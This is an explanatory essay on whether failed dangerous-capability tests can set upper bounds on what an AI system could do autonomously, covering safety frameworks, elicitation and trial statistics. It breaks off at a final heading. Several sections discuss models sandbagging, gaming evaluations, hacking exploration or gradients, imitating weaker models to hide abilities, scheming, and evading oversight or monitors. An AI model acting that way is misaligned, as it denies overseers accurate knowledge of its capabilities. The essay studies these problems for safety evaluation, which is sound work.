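# Can tests of expert-defined dangerous tasks set an upper bound on what an AI system could do on its own?

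## What the tests ask and what an upper bound is

A dangerous capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do, or can help a person do, something that would cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States also run tests. The results feed into written company policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks. A framework sets capability thresholds and describes the protections the company wants in place once a model reaches each one, such as filters on dangerous requests, tighter security around the files that make up the model, or, in the extreme case, a halt to further development.

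The most direct test would ask volunteers to make a weapon and release it, so nobody can run it. Testers instead ask experts to break the harm into steps and draw up a *task list* of tasks whose completion would indicate the dangerous ability. Some are *proxy tasks*, which are safe or simpler substitutes for the harmful ones. The people who attempt the tasks are often *novices*, who have little or no training in the field. Testers usually want to measure *uplift*, which is how much better the novices do with the model than with other resources such as the internet.

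### Misuse, autonomous action and bounds

In misuse, a person causes harm with the model's help. The person has the motive, buys the materials and does the physical work, while the model explains, plans and troubleshoots. In autonomous action, the model runs as an *agent*, in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line, and carries out many steps itself without a person directing each one. The thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on severe risks, cover both things that a model might "help someone do" and things it might do "on its own".

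The distinction is about who does the work, regardless of whose idea the harm was. A criminal can give an agent a target and leave it to do the rest on its own, which is both misuse and autonomous action. An agent can also do damage that nobody asked for.

A *lower bound* on a model's capability is something that testers have shown the model can do. One clean success is enough to set it. An *upper bound* is a level that testers can show the model's capability does not exceed, under stated conditions, and it is much harder to get. The difficulty lies in *elicitation*, the prompting, tools, computing budget and extra training that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. Write p(s) for the rate at which a model completes some task under set-up s. The model's capability at that task is the largest p(s) across all the set-ups that somebody could realistically use. A test tries a few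 of them. If the best of those gave 20%, then

max p(s) ≥ 0.2

and the measurement alone puts nothing on the other side of the inequality. To write "≤" the testers need some further reason to think that no untried set-up would do much better. They also have to state the conditions, since a limit on a model with an hour of computing and no internet access is no limit on the same model with a week and a browser.

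OpenAI accepts the point in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and European law. It treats a single round of elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling", because better tools and techniques keep arriving. OpenAI also says on the same page that some evaluations can help show that a model has not reached a threshold. Both statements can be true only if ruling out a threshold depends partly on something besides the test score, and OpenAI names several candidates: attempts by human experts to provoke dangerous behaviour, outside evaluations and safety margins. The company adds that where it could not rule out a threshold, it has treated models as having crossed it, even without direct evidence.

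### One misuse test from start to finish

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete misuse test in unusual detail. The team, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, wanted to know whether a model helps non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

They began with a *threat model*, a description of who could cause which harm, by what steps and with what resources. Their model described an attacker with minimal technical education who aims to cause at least 100 casualties. They divided the attack into a chain of steps, from choosing a weapon and target, through getting materials and production, to deployment and evading defences. The researchers settled the opening steps themselves by giving each participant a type of weapon, a specific material,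 a target and a persona with a life history and motives. Participants had to plan the rest, so neither they nor the model could freely choose how to reach the same end.

Gupta and colleagues had experts grade every step that the participants planned. Testers with less time concentrate on the hard steps, which they first have to find. Holden Karnofsky, a former visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, suggested one way to find them in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A human expert plays a future AI model and advises novices over a chat channel. The transcripts show where the novices get stuck and when advice gets them past the problem, and testers can turn those points into quick automated questions for a real model.

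The Amazon study used a written plan as a proxy for an attack. Such a test is easy to run, but it leaves out what goes wrong when someone tries to follow the plan. Karnofsky describes a closer proxy, which is laboratory work on a pathogen that does not spread among humans but presents similar practical difficulties. He lists question-and-answer tests in chemistry and biology among the easiest to run. These simpler tests were the most common kind in 2024.

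Participants in the biological scenarios needed at least one completed college-level course in a field such as microbiology or genetics, but could have no more than an unfinished undergraduate major or minor, or equivalent experience. The nuclear scenarios had no minimum requirement. Some participants planned on a single day with internet search only, others planned on a single day with the model, and the rest planned with internet search on the first day and revised their plans with the model's help on the second. This let the researchers measure the model's value in creating a plan from nothing separately from its value in improving an existing one.

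Specialists then graded each plan without knowing which arrangement had produced it. They scored each step for accuracy and completeness on an eleven-point scale and estimated its chance of success. They also estimated the chance that the whole plan would deliver the weapon and cause mass casualties. The threshold was "material" uplift, meaning a difference between plans made with and without the model that was statistically significant and large enough to matter.

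Gupta and colleagues found confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, although by one of their measures the model gave expert-level instructions across the fields. Both results can hold because uplift is a difference between groups of people. If novices do about as well with a search engine, the difference is small however good the model's advice is. A finding of no uplift therefore sets no upper bound on what the model knows, and still less on what it could do with tools.

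### Tripwires and limit evals

A test like this needs a target: some ability that would justify costly protections if a model had it. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) calls such an ability a *tripwire*. The idea belongs to what he terms if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. (Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

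His best-known example is the adviser to a non-expert. The tripwire is an AI that can advise someone interactively, as well as a human expert could, so that this person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The person in question has a college education and a moderate amount of time and money, but no deep expertise. Karnofsky proposes five more tripwires:

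- raising a moderately resourced state's chemical or biological weapons programme to the level of a top team of experts;
- bringing such a state's cyber operations up to par with the leading intelligence services;
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws;
- making professional persuasion dramatically cheaper for a given effect;
- automating or greatly accelerating AI research itself.

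Only the item on AI research describes a model taking over a whole job from people. This was partly deliberate. Karnofsky grants that AI able to do research by itself in many fields might bring many separate risks, and he uses AI research as an early warning for all of them. He argues that developers are likely to push hardest on that skill, and that it gives quick feedback and needs little physical presence. He mentions planning, coordination and evasion of oversight as possible further tripwires but leaves them off the main list.

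For each tripwire, Karnofsky sketches a *limit eval*, the hardest test of the ability that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For the weapon adviser, the model must guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still lack the tripwire ability, since a controlled laboratory is an easier setting than the real world. But no practical test could then settle the question, and Karnofsky thinks developers should assume a strong possibility that the model has the ability and act on that assumption.

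Limit evals are slow and expensive, so testers mostly use them as a reference point for designing cheaper tests. They look for an easier task that a model would have to manage in order to pass the limit eval. If the model does badly on the easier task, Karnofsky counts that as evidence that the model hasn't reached the tripwire. For example, a model that can't answer textbook questions about microbiology probably can't coach anyone through laboratory work. Passing the easier task proves little about whether the model could pass the limit eval. Failing it is evidence against the dangerous capability only if the task really is a prerequisite for the harm, by whatever route the harm might come.

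Karnofsky warned that a model that seems to lack an ability may show it with different prompts, further training or more tools, so he wanted experienced people to make a serious effort to get the best out of it. He also wanted a buffer, with protections triggered when the tests suggest that a tripwire is near. He expected easy tests to become less useful once models do well on them, because the results would be neither reassuring nor clearly alarming. Anthropic had a similar problem by February 2026. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

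### How the companies word their thresholds

All three leading American developers have revised their policies, or promised to, during 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is in version 3.4, effective from 8 July. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February and records a change in May to the threshold for novel weapons. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also governs Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April and added a lower tier of thresholds for harm that is significant but less than severe.

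OpenAI's position is less settled. The thresholds in its Preparedness Framework date from April 2025, and its Frontier Governance Framework repeats the biological ones almost word for word. On 18 August 2026, after a security incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite prompted by models approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI was still classifying models under the Preparedness Framework in September.

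The table sorts the main biological and autonomy thresholds, with one on cyberattack, by who carries out the steps.

| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: biological and chemical, High | Help novices, well beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, to create known threats | A person |
| OpenAI: biological and chemical, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat; or, with equipment attached, complete the whole production cycle "without human intervention" | A person in the first case, the model in the second |
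| OpenAI: cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems; or plan and execute new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | The model |
| OpenAI: AI self-improvement, Critical | Fully automate AI research and development | The model |
| Anthropic: non-novel weapons | Significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and deploy, a chemical or biological weapon | A person |
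| Anthropic: novel weapons | Replace the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | A team of people |
| Anthropic: misaligned systems | Carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe, given wide access and "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge" | The model |
| Anthropic: automated research | Fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams | The model, alone or alongside people |
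| Google: CBRN uplift level 1 | Give "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", adding expected harm on a severe scale | A person |
| Google: stealth and situational awareness | Understand its own deployment and get round basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out its undermining human control | The model |
| Google: AI research automation level 1 | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | The model |

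For biological harm, the thresholds usually describe a person who gets help from a model. Only the second half of OpenAI's Critical level describes a model that creates a biological threat without human involvement. Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes close because it includes weapons development among its fields, but the company's evaluations for it currently concentrate on AI research. The other autonomy thresholds concern sabotage, evasion of oversight and the speed of AI progress, which tests of growing and handling pathogens were not designed to measure.

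OpenAI has a category for the missing combination, called Long-range Autonomy, in which a model carries out a long enough series of actions to cause one of the High-level harms without a human directing it. In the 2025 document this is a "research category", which means that OpenAI studies it but has set no threshold for it. But a model that reaches High or Critical in one of the main categories does trigger a report on the safeguards against the model itself.

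A company can conclude that a model has a dangerous capability, that it lacks it, or that the capability cannot be ruled out. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. In the terms used above, it had failed to establish an upper bound, and it responded by applying its strictest security rules to work on the model. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* reported that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

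A developer relies on an upper bound when it concludes that a model has *not* reached a threshold. If Google's assessment finds that a model has reached none of the listed levels, the company deems the risk acceptable for further development and deployment, "because it should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to severe harm. Google tries to give its models suitable tools and computing power in testing, and it sets warning thresholds below the critical levels. It also admits that outsiders may put far more effort into eliciting dangerous abilities than its own testers do.

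Suppose novices with access to a model fail every item on a well-made task list. They followed a route that experts had laid out, did the work themselves, and used their own judgement about the model's advice. What can we infer from their failure about what the same model could do on its own, given a goal, a set of tools and a computing budget?

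## When failing a task list would limit what a model can do

A test score is an upper bound only if an argument supports treating it as one. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the nonprofit AI safety group Redwood Research, sets out the steps of such an argument. Redwood defines a capability evaluation strictly, as one that produces an upper bound on the model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment, so a test that yields only a lower bound doesn't qualify.

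### From a proxy task to a limit

One of Redwood's examples is a company that has a model write code and worries about backdoors, which are hidden flaws that would let an intruder in later. The testers take four steps:

1. Specify a risk metric. Here it is the number of backdoors that the model inserts over the whole deployment.
2. Construct a proxy task. The testers write programming problems and have the model try to slip in backdoors while the company's monitoring runs.
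3. Elicit the model's capabilities. A red team, meaning people who play the attacker, prompts the model to carry out the most promising attacks.
4. Extrapolate. The testers turn the results on the proxy task into a conservative estimate of the number of backdoors in the real deployment.

A trial with novices follows the same steps. The metric might be the chance that an amateur makes a working weapon, and the proxy task might be a safe laboratory procedure. Elicitation is whatever the novices get out of the model in the time they have. Extrapolation is the step from their failure in the laboratory to a claim about what would happen in the world.

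Redwood distinguishes two kinds of elicitation by what each is meant to limit. *Human-bounding elicitation* estimates the most that a human adversary could get from the model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or giving it tools. *Generalization-bounding elicitation* estimates the most that the model might do without anyone asking, because something in its deployment triggers dangerous behaviour that the tests did not. Both kinds use a stand-in that has to be at least as dangerous as what it replaces. Testers use a red team in place of the human adversary, and in place of the model they use a version built to behave as badly as the real one plausibly could.

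Checking the human stand-in is fairly simple because it means comparing labour and skill. Redwood imagines a red team of 100 full-time contractors, which is more people than the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists, and each contractor is probably more skilled. If this team can't get the model to do something dangerous, a smaller and less skilled group with the same model probably can't either. The comparison still holds after some technical progress, because the contractors can read the same newly published methods for getting more out of models as the terrorists can, then run their tests again. It no longer holds when anyone can download the model, since no developer can hire a team to match the whole machine-learning research community.

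A larger or better red team helps much less in setting an upper bound on what a model might do by itself than on what people might do with it. In misuse, people do part of the work of finding a dangerous method, and the developer can pay for more of that work than the attacker can. When a model acts alone, it does the searching, and its best methods may not be ones that people would think of. Redwood points to agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, that called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human experts did. If testers had trained those agents to copy the experts, they might have measured how well the agents imitate people and missed what they could do in their own way. The testers need a stand-in model that performs at least as well as the real one would, and they can't establish that by counting contractors.

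The case of a criminal who gives an agent a target and leaves it to work falls partly under each heading. Testers can match the criminal's prompts, tools and spending, so the comparison of skill still helps if they give an agent the same goal and let it run. Watching novices ask a chatbot for advice can't replace that test.

### Outperforming the attacker

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a similar distinction with regulators in mind in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They accept that tests can in principle assess the risk of misuse from an existing model, provided the testers are better than the attackers at finding and exploiting every way of using the model for harm. If these testers try everything and fail, it is reasonable to assume that the attackers would fail too.

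This standard is hard to meet, and Barnett and Thiergart do not think that current tests meet it. Testers can gain an advantage over attackers by using versions of the model without safety training, or by fine-tuning a model for the dangerous task. They lose that advantage if attackers can do the same, so the test's conclusion depends on the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). If the weights are stolen or openly released, attackers can do nearly everything the testers can. Testers can probably outdo amateurs, but a state may have specialists and secret knowledge that no company can match.

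Barnett and Thiergart reject the inference altogether for autonomous systems. They argue that nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out a model's best performance, and that the same model has sometimes gone from failing nearly all of a set of tasks to passing most of them when given new tools. This matters less for misuse, where testers need to consider only the abilities that people can draw out. A misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might be better at using its own abilities than the testers were at finding them.

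Two other points in their paper apply to task lists. A model can learn from the material it is given during a task, so one that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous project might pick up what it lacks while working on it. Testers can also fine-tune a model only on examples they have. They can train it on known software flaws, but not on a kind of flaw that nobody has discovered, which the model might still be able to find.

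How strongly a failed test suggests that a model lacks a capability depends on how likely a capable model would have been to fail the same test. Sometimes that is very unlikely, so Barnett and Thiergart go too far when they conclude, as a general rule, that failed tests do not by themselves give strong evidence that a capability is missing. They do show that no one can tell from a score alone how likely a capable model would have been to fail.

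### Hubinger's conditions

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, is more hopeful about tests of capability. He separates whether a model could do something if it tried from whether it would try. On the first question, he thinks testers can trust a negative result if a certain kind of interference is absent, and that the kind that matters depends on how they ran the test.

| How the testers look for the ability | What they must be able to rule out |
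|---|---|
| Prompting alone | *Evaluation gaming*: the model detects the test and fails on purpose |
| Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding | *Exploration hacking*: the model never tries the successful behaviour, so the training has nothing to reward |
| Fine-tuning on worked examples from the same pool as the test questions | *Gradient hacking*: the model interferes with the way training changes it |

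Hubinger thinks gradient hacking is so difficult that testers could probably trust the last method until models are well beyond human ability, except with unusual designs, such as a model that can edit its own weights.

Ruling out evaluation gaming has become harder. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that signs of models noticing a test had risen from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in an experimental model. Noticing a test is different from deliberately failing it, which the experiments on sandbagging address. But testers who only prompt a model can no longer assume that it treats the test as ordinary work.

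Redwood Research discusses Hubinger's argument and worries about "more boring failures" than gradient hacking. Worked examples are expensive, and a handful may not be enough to bring out an ability. Redwood also describes a developer who has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five chosen at random, and tests it on the rest, which happen to include colluding with another model. If the model underperforms only on collusion, training on the other tasks may never correct it, and the low score looks like inability.

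Even where Hubinger's conditions hold, the testers learn only that the model can't do these tasks, or others from the same pool, after being trained to do them. That would settle a dispute about elicitation, but it wouldn't show that every way of causing the harm requires doing tasks from that pool.

### Is a positive guarantee possible?

Apollo Research's *We need a science of evals*, a post from early 2024, argued that the field should aim for more than a record of failed attempts. Apollo, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, wanted evaluators to be able to state, for example, that a bad outcome has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening under normal conditions of use. It compared evaluation with aviation, where engineers test materials across ranges of temperature and humidity before anyone boards the plane.

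Commenters on *we need a science of evals* objected to the comparison. One pointed out that an airline wants a lower bound on how far a plane can safely fly, not an upper bound. Another questioned the need for upper bounds at all, arguing that a single frightening demonstration can move policy, so testers might do better to become very good at finding demonstrations quickly. The same reader noted that planes are safe because their operators keep them within known conditions. A few variables describe most of those conditions, while the situations in which people use language models vary in far more ways.

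Apollo's side replied that people will treat a clean set of results as reassuring whatever caveats the testers attach, especially when a release depends on those results. It argued that the field therefore has to deal with people inferring that a model is safe because it failed the tasks, and should build tests that give positive guarantees if possible, though it left open whether this is possible.

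An aircraft is certified for stated conditions, and the airline must stay within them. A developer could likewise get a bound by testing an agent with certain tools, a fixed computing budget and no internet access, then deploying it only under those restrictions. The bound would apply only under those conditions, but the developer could enforce them. No one can do that for a model that customers may connect to whatever tools they like.

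In a later exchange, *Why are you sure that effective "evals" can exist even in principle?*, the questioner thought it hopeless to seek proof that a model will never be capable of something, whatever elicitation techniques appear later. Such proof would take something close to a complete science of AI. The respondent agreed on this point and proposed that evaluators instead forecast a range for what a model could do if, say, a motivated group spent $1 million on improving it four years from now. The developer would treat the model differently if the upper end of that range, at 95%, crossed a threshold.

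Such a forecast is easier to make, but it measures effort by the money and labour that people put into using a model, so it suits misuse better than a model acting on its own. Researchers haven't met even this standard for most harms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that testers generally still can't show that a model lacks a particular dangerous ability or tendency.

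### Five premises

People who move from a clean misuse test to a claim about autonomy seldom spell out the steps. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, name three assumptions behind evaluations in general: that the threat modelling is comprehensive, that the proxy tasks are valid and that elicitation is adequate. The argument from novices' failure to a limit on an agent needs more than that. In reconstruction, it has five premises:

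1. The task list covers every route to the harm.
2. A person working with the model does at least as well as the model does alone.
3. The testers drew out everything that the model could use.
4. The budgets for testing, and the number of agents in the tests, match those in deployment.
5. The result does not expire.

For a given number of attempts, the premises about routes and about the person give a chain of inequalities:

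P(agent causes the harm) ≤ P(agent completes the list) ≤ P(person with the model completes the list)

If every way of causing the harm requires completing the listed tasks, and working with a person doesn't reduce what the model can do, then an agent's chance of causing the harm alone can't exceed the chance that the person and model together complete the tasks. The test measures how often they do. That result limits what the agent could do alone only if the testers got the best out of the model, gave it as many attempts as it will have in use, and measured it under conditions that still hold. If any of these premises fails, the conclusion may still be true, but the test no longer supports it.

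#### Coverage of routes

A task can be alarming without being a prerequisite for the harm. Duvenaud (2024), in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, gives the example of a model that guesses someone's password by looking at them. That would frighten anybody, but a model that can't do it could still be dangerous. Failing a list of tasks limits what a model can do only if the experts know that the harm can't be caused without those tasks.

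Google DeepMind made an explicit claim of this kind in a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The case concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) disputed the need for stealth, citing two accidents. In 2012, a faulty code release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines.

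Both accidents show that privileged access and one bad change that passes the ordinary checks can be enough to cause severe harm, which a test of stealth would miss. Nobody hid anything in either accident, so they don't show that a model could sabotage a company on purpose and get away with it.

Some dangerous abilities may have no tasks that test them. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared existing benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies that matter under the EU's AI Act. It found that none of them covered evading human oversight, self-replication or AI research. Developers' own test suites include some of these, but there is little reason to include them in a list built for biological misuse.

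#### The person and the model

A person with a model can do whatever the model can if the person is able to step aside and let it work. In a novice trial the participant usually can't. The model gives advice through a chat window, and the novice has to understand the advice, trust the right parts of it and carry it out in the available time. If any of these steps goes wrong, the pair may do worse than the model would with direct control of the tools. In laboratory work, however, the person may contribute a great deal, because the model can't do the physical work itself. Whether the pair can do everything the model could do alone therefore depends on the task, and comparing the two arrangements can test it.

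#### Elicitation when the model does not cooperate

The human-bounding comparison of skill and labour supports the elicitation premise for misuse, and Hubinger's conditions support it for the tasks on the list. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) shows why neither is enough if the model might be hiding abilities. Mahran treats both the testers and the model as limited in what they can tell apart. If the model can distinguish everything the testers can and more, and can also work out how they see the test, it can answer exactly as a weaker model would, and the testers can't detect this from its behaviour. A weaker model can't imitate a stronger one in the same way, because it has to give the same answer to two inputs that look identical to it.

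Mahran concludes that testing behaviour alone can show that a model draws some distinction, but can't show that it fails to draw one unless the testers assume the model is cooperating. Pushing the model harder doesn't help if it perfectly imitates a model that fails to draw the distinction, though a more discerning evaluator can help if the imitation is imperfect. The proof concerns an idealised model that can compute the imitation, so it doesn't establish how often real models imitate in this way.

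#### Expiry

Redwood handles changing conditions by applying elicitation to a *stationary deployment*, in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed, and repeating the tests as tools and training methods improve. This can work while the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can respond to a bad result, but nobody can withdraw the weights once they are public.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) accepts a lack of capability as evidence of safety, but requires an allowance for sandbagging and for later gains from further training or added tools. According to external reviewers, Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro assumes that if a model stays below the warning threshold, models developed before the next regular test will stay below the critical level. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*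 objects that developers are working to improve many of the abilities in question, because abilities such as situational awareness also make a model more useful. The reviewers wanted the safety case to state what observation would invalidate it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which works through a safety case on scheming in detail, expects any future version of that case to drop the argument from inability.

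### What a run of failures rules out

The premise about budgets is the one that lends itself to calculation. Suppose that testers run n independent trials of a task and the model fails them all. If its true success rate is p, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

Any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. Drug regulators use the approximation and call it the "rule of three". *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that if a side effect did not show up in a trial, the drug may still cause it, but probably at a rate below 3/n.

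The next table shows the bound for several values of n and what each bound would mean for someone who can make 100 independent attempts.

| Trials, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 99.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

These are the highest rates consistent with the data. The true rate may be zero, but a developer who wants an upper bound has to assume the worst case. A model that fails sixty times in a row could still be almost certain to succeed at least once if someone ran a hundred copies of it. To be 95% confident that the chance of any success in deployment is below 1%, testers need about 300 failed trials for every attempt the deployment will allow.

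*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) suggests that such arguments should require 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. If the model never succeeds in testing, reaching that confidence takes about 4,600 trials per task. Testers can run that many trials when a model answers a question in seconds, but not when each trial takes weeks of laboratory work with human participants. Even a model with a 0.1% success rate would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts.

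#### Why a few failures can still be strong evidence

A model that succeeds half the time has less than one chance in a thousand of failing ten times in a row, so ten failures are good evidence that the model isn't reliably capable. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a definition under which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Ten trials may be enough to test for capability in that sense, but they are too few when a single lucky success would be catastrophic.

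In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean result, meaning no observed harm, should shift belief between a dangerous model and a safer one. She mainly compares a model that produces harm at some rate with another that does so half as often. With 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1%, a clean result is 1.4 times as strong as evidence as one observed harm. At a rate of 0.1%, one observed harm is instead 1.7 times as strong as a clean result. For very rare harms, no test of practical size can distinguish the two models.

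Kaur's remedy is a more discriminating test. If a red-team campaign would draw harm from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time, a single campaign that finds nothing is as strong evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 clean prompts aimed at a one-in-a-thousand harm. This is the strongest argument for a short list of hard, well-chosen tasks. But the 90% is an assumption. To establish it for a real test, the testers would have to know how often a dangerous model produces harm under testing, which depends again on the premise about elicitation.

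#### Attempts that build on each other

Multiplying out the chances as in the table assumes that every attempt starts afresh. An agent can save its files and carry on from where it failed. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study a task with several milestones, which testers examine by starting the agent at each milestone in turn. If every milestone has the same small success rate p, there are k milestones and the agent makes B attempts, the chance of finishing is about

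- B × p^k if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning
- (Bp)^k / k! if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed

With four milestones, a tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the risk by about ten in the first case and by about 10,000 in the second.

The researchers applied this to a published test in which two early Gemini models each failed all ten unguided runs at each of four milestones. They calculated how many attempts an agent could make before they could no longer say, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completion was at most 1%. The same failures give a limit of at least 169 attempts if each failure erases all progress, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt, but 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

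Both figures depend on two strong assumptions. The first is that the agent must pass through the milestones in order, with no alternative route. The second is that its chance of passing each milestone never exceeds the chance testers measured from a prepared starting point, whatever has happened earlier in the run. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the test does not check this second assumption. It fails if the agent improves with practice, or if the attempts share a hidden cause. If one missing fact accounts for every failure, testers learn little more from sixty failures than from one, and an agent that comes across the fact may then succeed repeatedly.

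#### Tasks from the same distribution

The bound of 3/n applies to the model's average success rate over the set of tasks from which the trials were sampled. If testers pick 60 questions at random from a large bank and the model fails them all, the bound limits its average score on the whole bank. Barnett and Thiergart accept such predictions for tasks from the same set, but note that real-world tasks don't come from a standardised set. Experts also don't draw a task list at random from all the ways of causing a harm, since nobody has a catalogue of them.

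Random sampling wouldn't solve the problem for an agent that picks its own route. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success on ten of the 1,000 possible routes to a goal and no chance on the rest. Testers who try 60 routes at random will miss all ten good ones more than half the time. When they do, they will report an upper bound of 4.9% on the model's average success rate. That bound is correct, because the average over all the routes is 0.8%. But an agent that can recognise a promising route will take one of the ten and probably succeed.

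Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, separate this problem, which they call distribution shift, from the problem of scale. Their method addresses scale. Instead of recording whether each query produced a dangerous answer, they estimated the probability that it would, and studied how the largest of these probabilities grow as the number of queries rises. If query i has probability p_i, the chance of at least one dangerous answer across n queries is

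1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n)

Misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk across 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Testers can therefore sometimes predict a rare failure before it first happens. But the forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the earlier ones, and the misuse experiments used attackers who did not adapt to the model's answers.

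Duvenaud describes a similar approach to testing for sabotage, which he worked on with a team at Anthropic. The team gathered statistics on single interactions, simulated the hundreds of thousands that would occur in a year of deployment, and worked backwards to a threshold for the test. He still asked whether the tests measured the hard part of a real attack, which might be waiting for the right moment.

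When dangerous situations rarely come up in testing, choosing questions more cleverly may not help either. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves this for tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs. If the number of tests multiplied by each test's chance of hitting such a situation is around one or less, some error remains however the testers choose their questions, even if they adapt each question to the previous answers. Examining the model's internal workings can avoid this limit if the dangerous behaviour leaves a detectable trace there.

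## Expert judgement in choosing tasks and reading results

The experts who write a task list have to decide which tasks cover every route to the harm, and they usually also decide how well a model must do to count as dangerous. There is no history of AI-enabled catastrophes to check either decision against, so both rest on expert judgement.

### From a threat to a test

Engineers in safety-critical industries have two standard ways of breaking down a disaster. In fault tree analysis, they start with the disaster and work backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. In event tree analysis, they start with a first event, such as a failed component, and follow what could happen next. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build on both. The team, mostly from the risk-management organisation SaferAI, describes an attack as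 a sequence of steps. In simplified form, its estimate of the yearly harm is

attackers × attempts per attacker × p_1 × p_2 × … × p_k × damage per success

where each p is the chance of completing a step once the earlier ones have succeeded.

The formula shows why testers concentrate on the hard steps. If attackers already complete a step 95% of the time, a model's help with it can raise the total by about 5% at most. If they complete it 2% of the time, good advice could increase the total many times over.

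Murray and colleagues describe how Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) found the hard steps in cyberattacks, using experts' estimates of the resources each step takes and more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI. They counted a step as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the resources for the whole attack.

Nobody has comparable records for biological weapons, so OpenAI hypothesizes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that one of the main bottlenecks for a novice is learning laboratory work, especially troubleshooting and the tacit knowledge gained by doing it. All four of the company's automated tests for the High biological threshold examine those skills.

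For the Critical threshold, OpenAI names other bottlenecks, including creative ideas and the design of new pathogens. Having the model design a pathogen would be unsafe, so the testers use harmless substitutes. In one test, the model predicts how small changes affect SHP2, a well-studied human protein, and in another it predicts how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve. OpenAI argues that the SHP2 task is more constrained than open-ended design, so a low score may indicate that the model is far from Critical. This argument uses Karnofsky's reasoning about prerequisites, and it works only if an attacker would need that kind of design skill.

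### The Virology Capabilities Test

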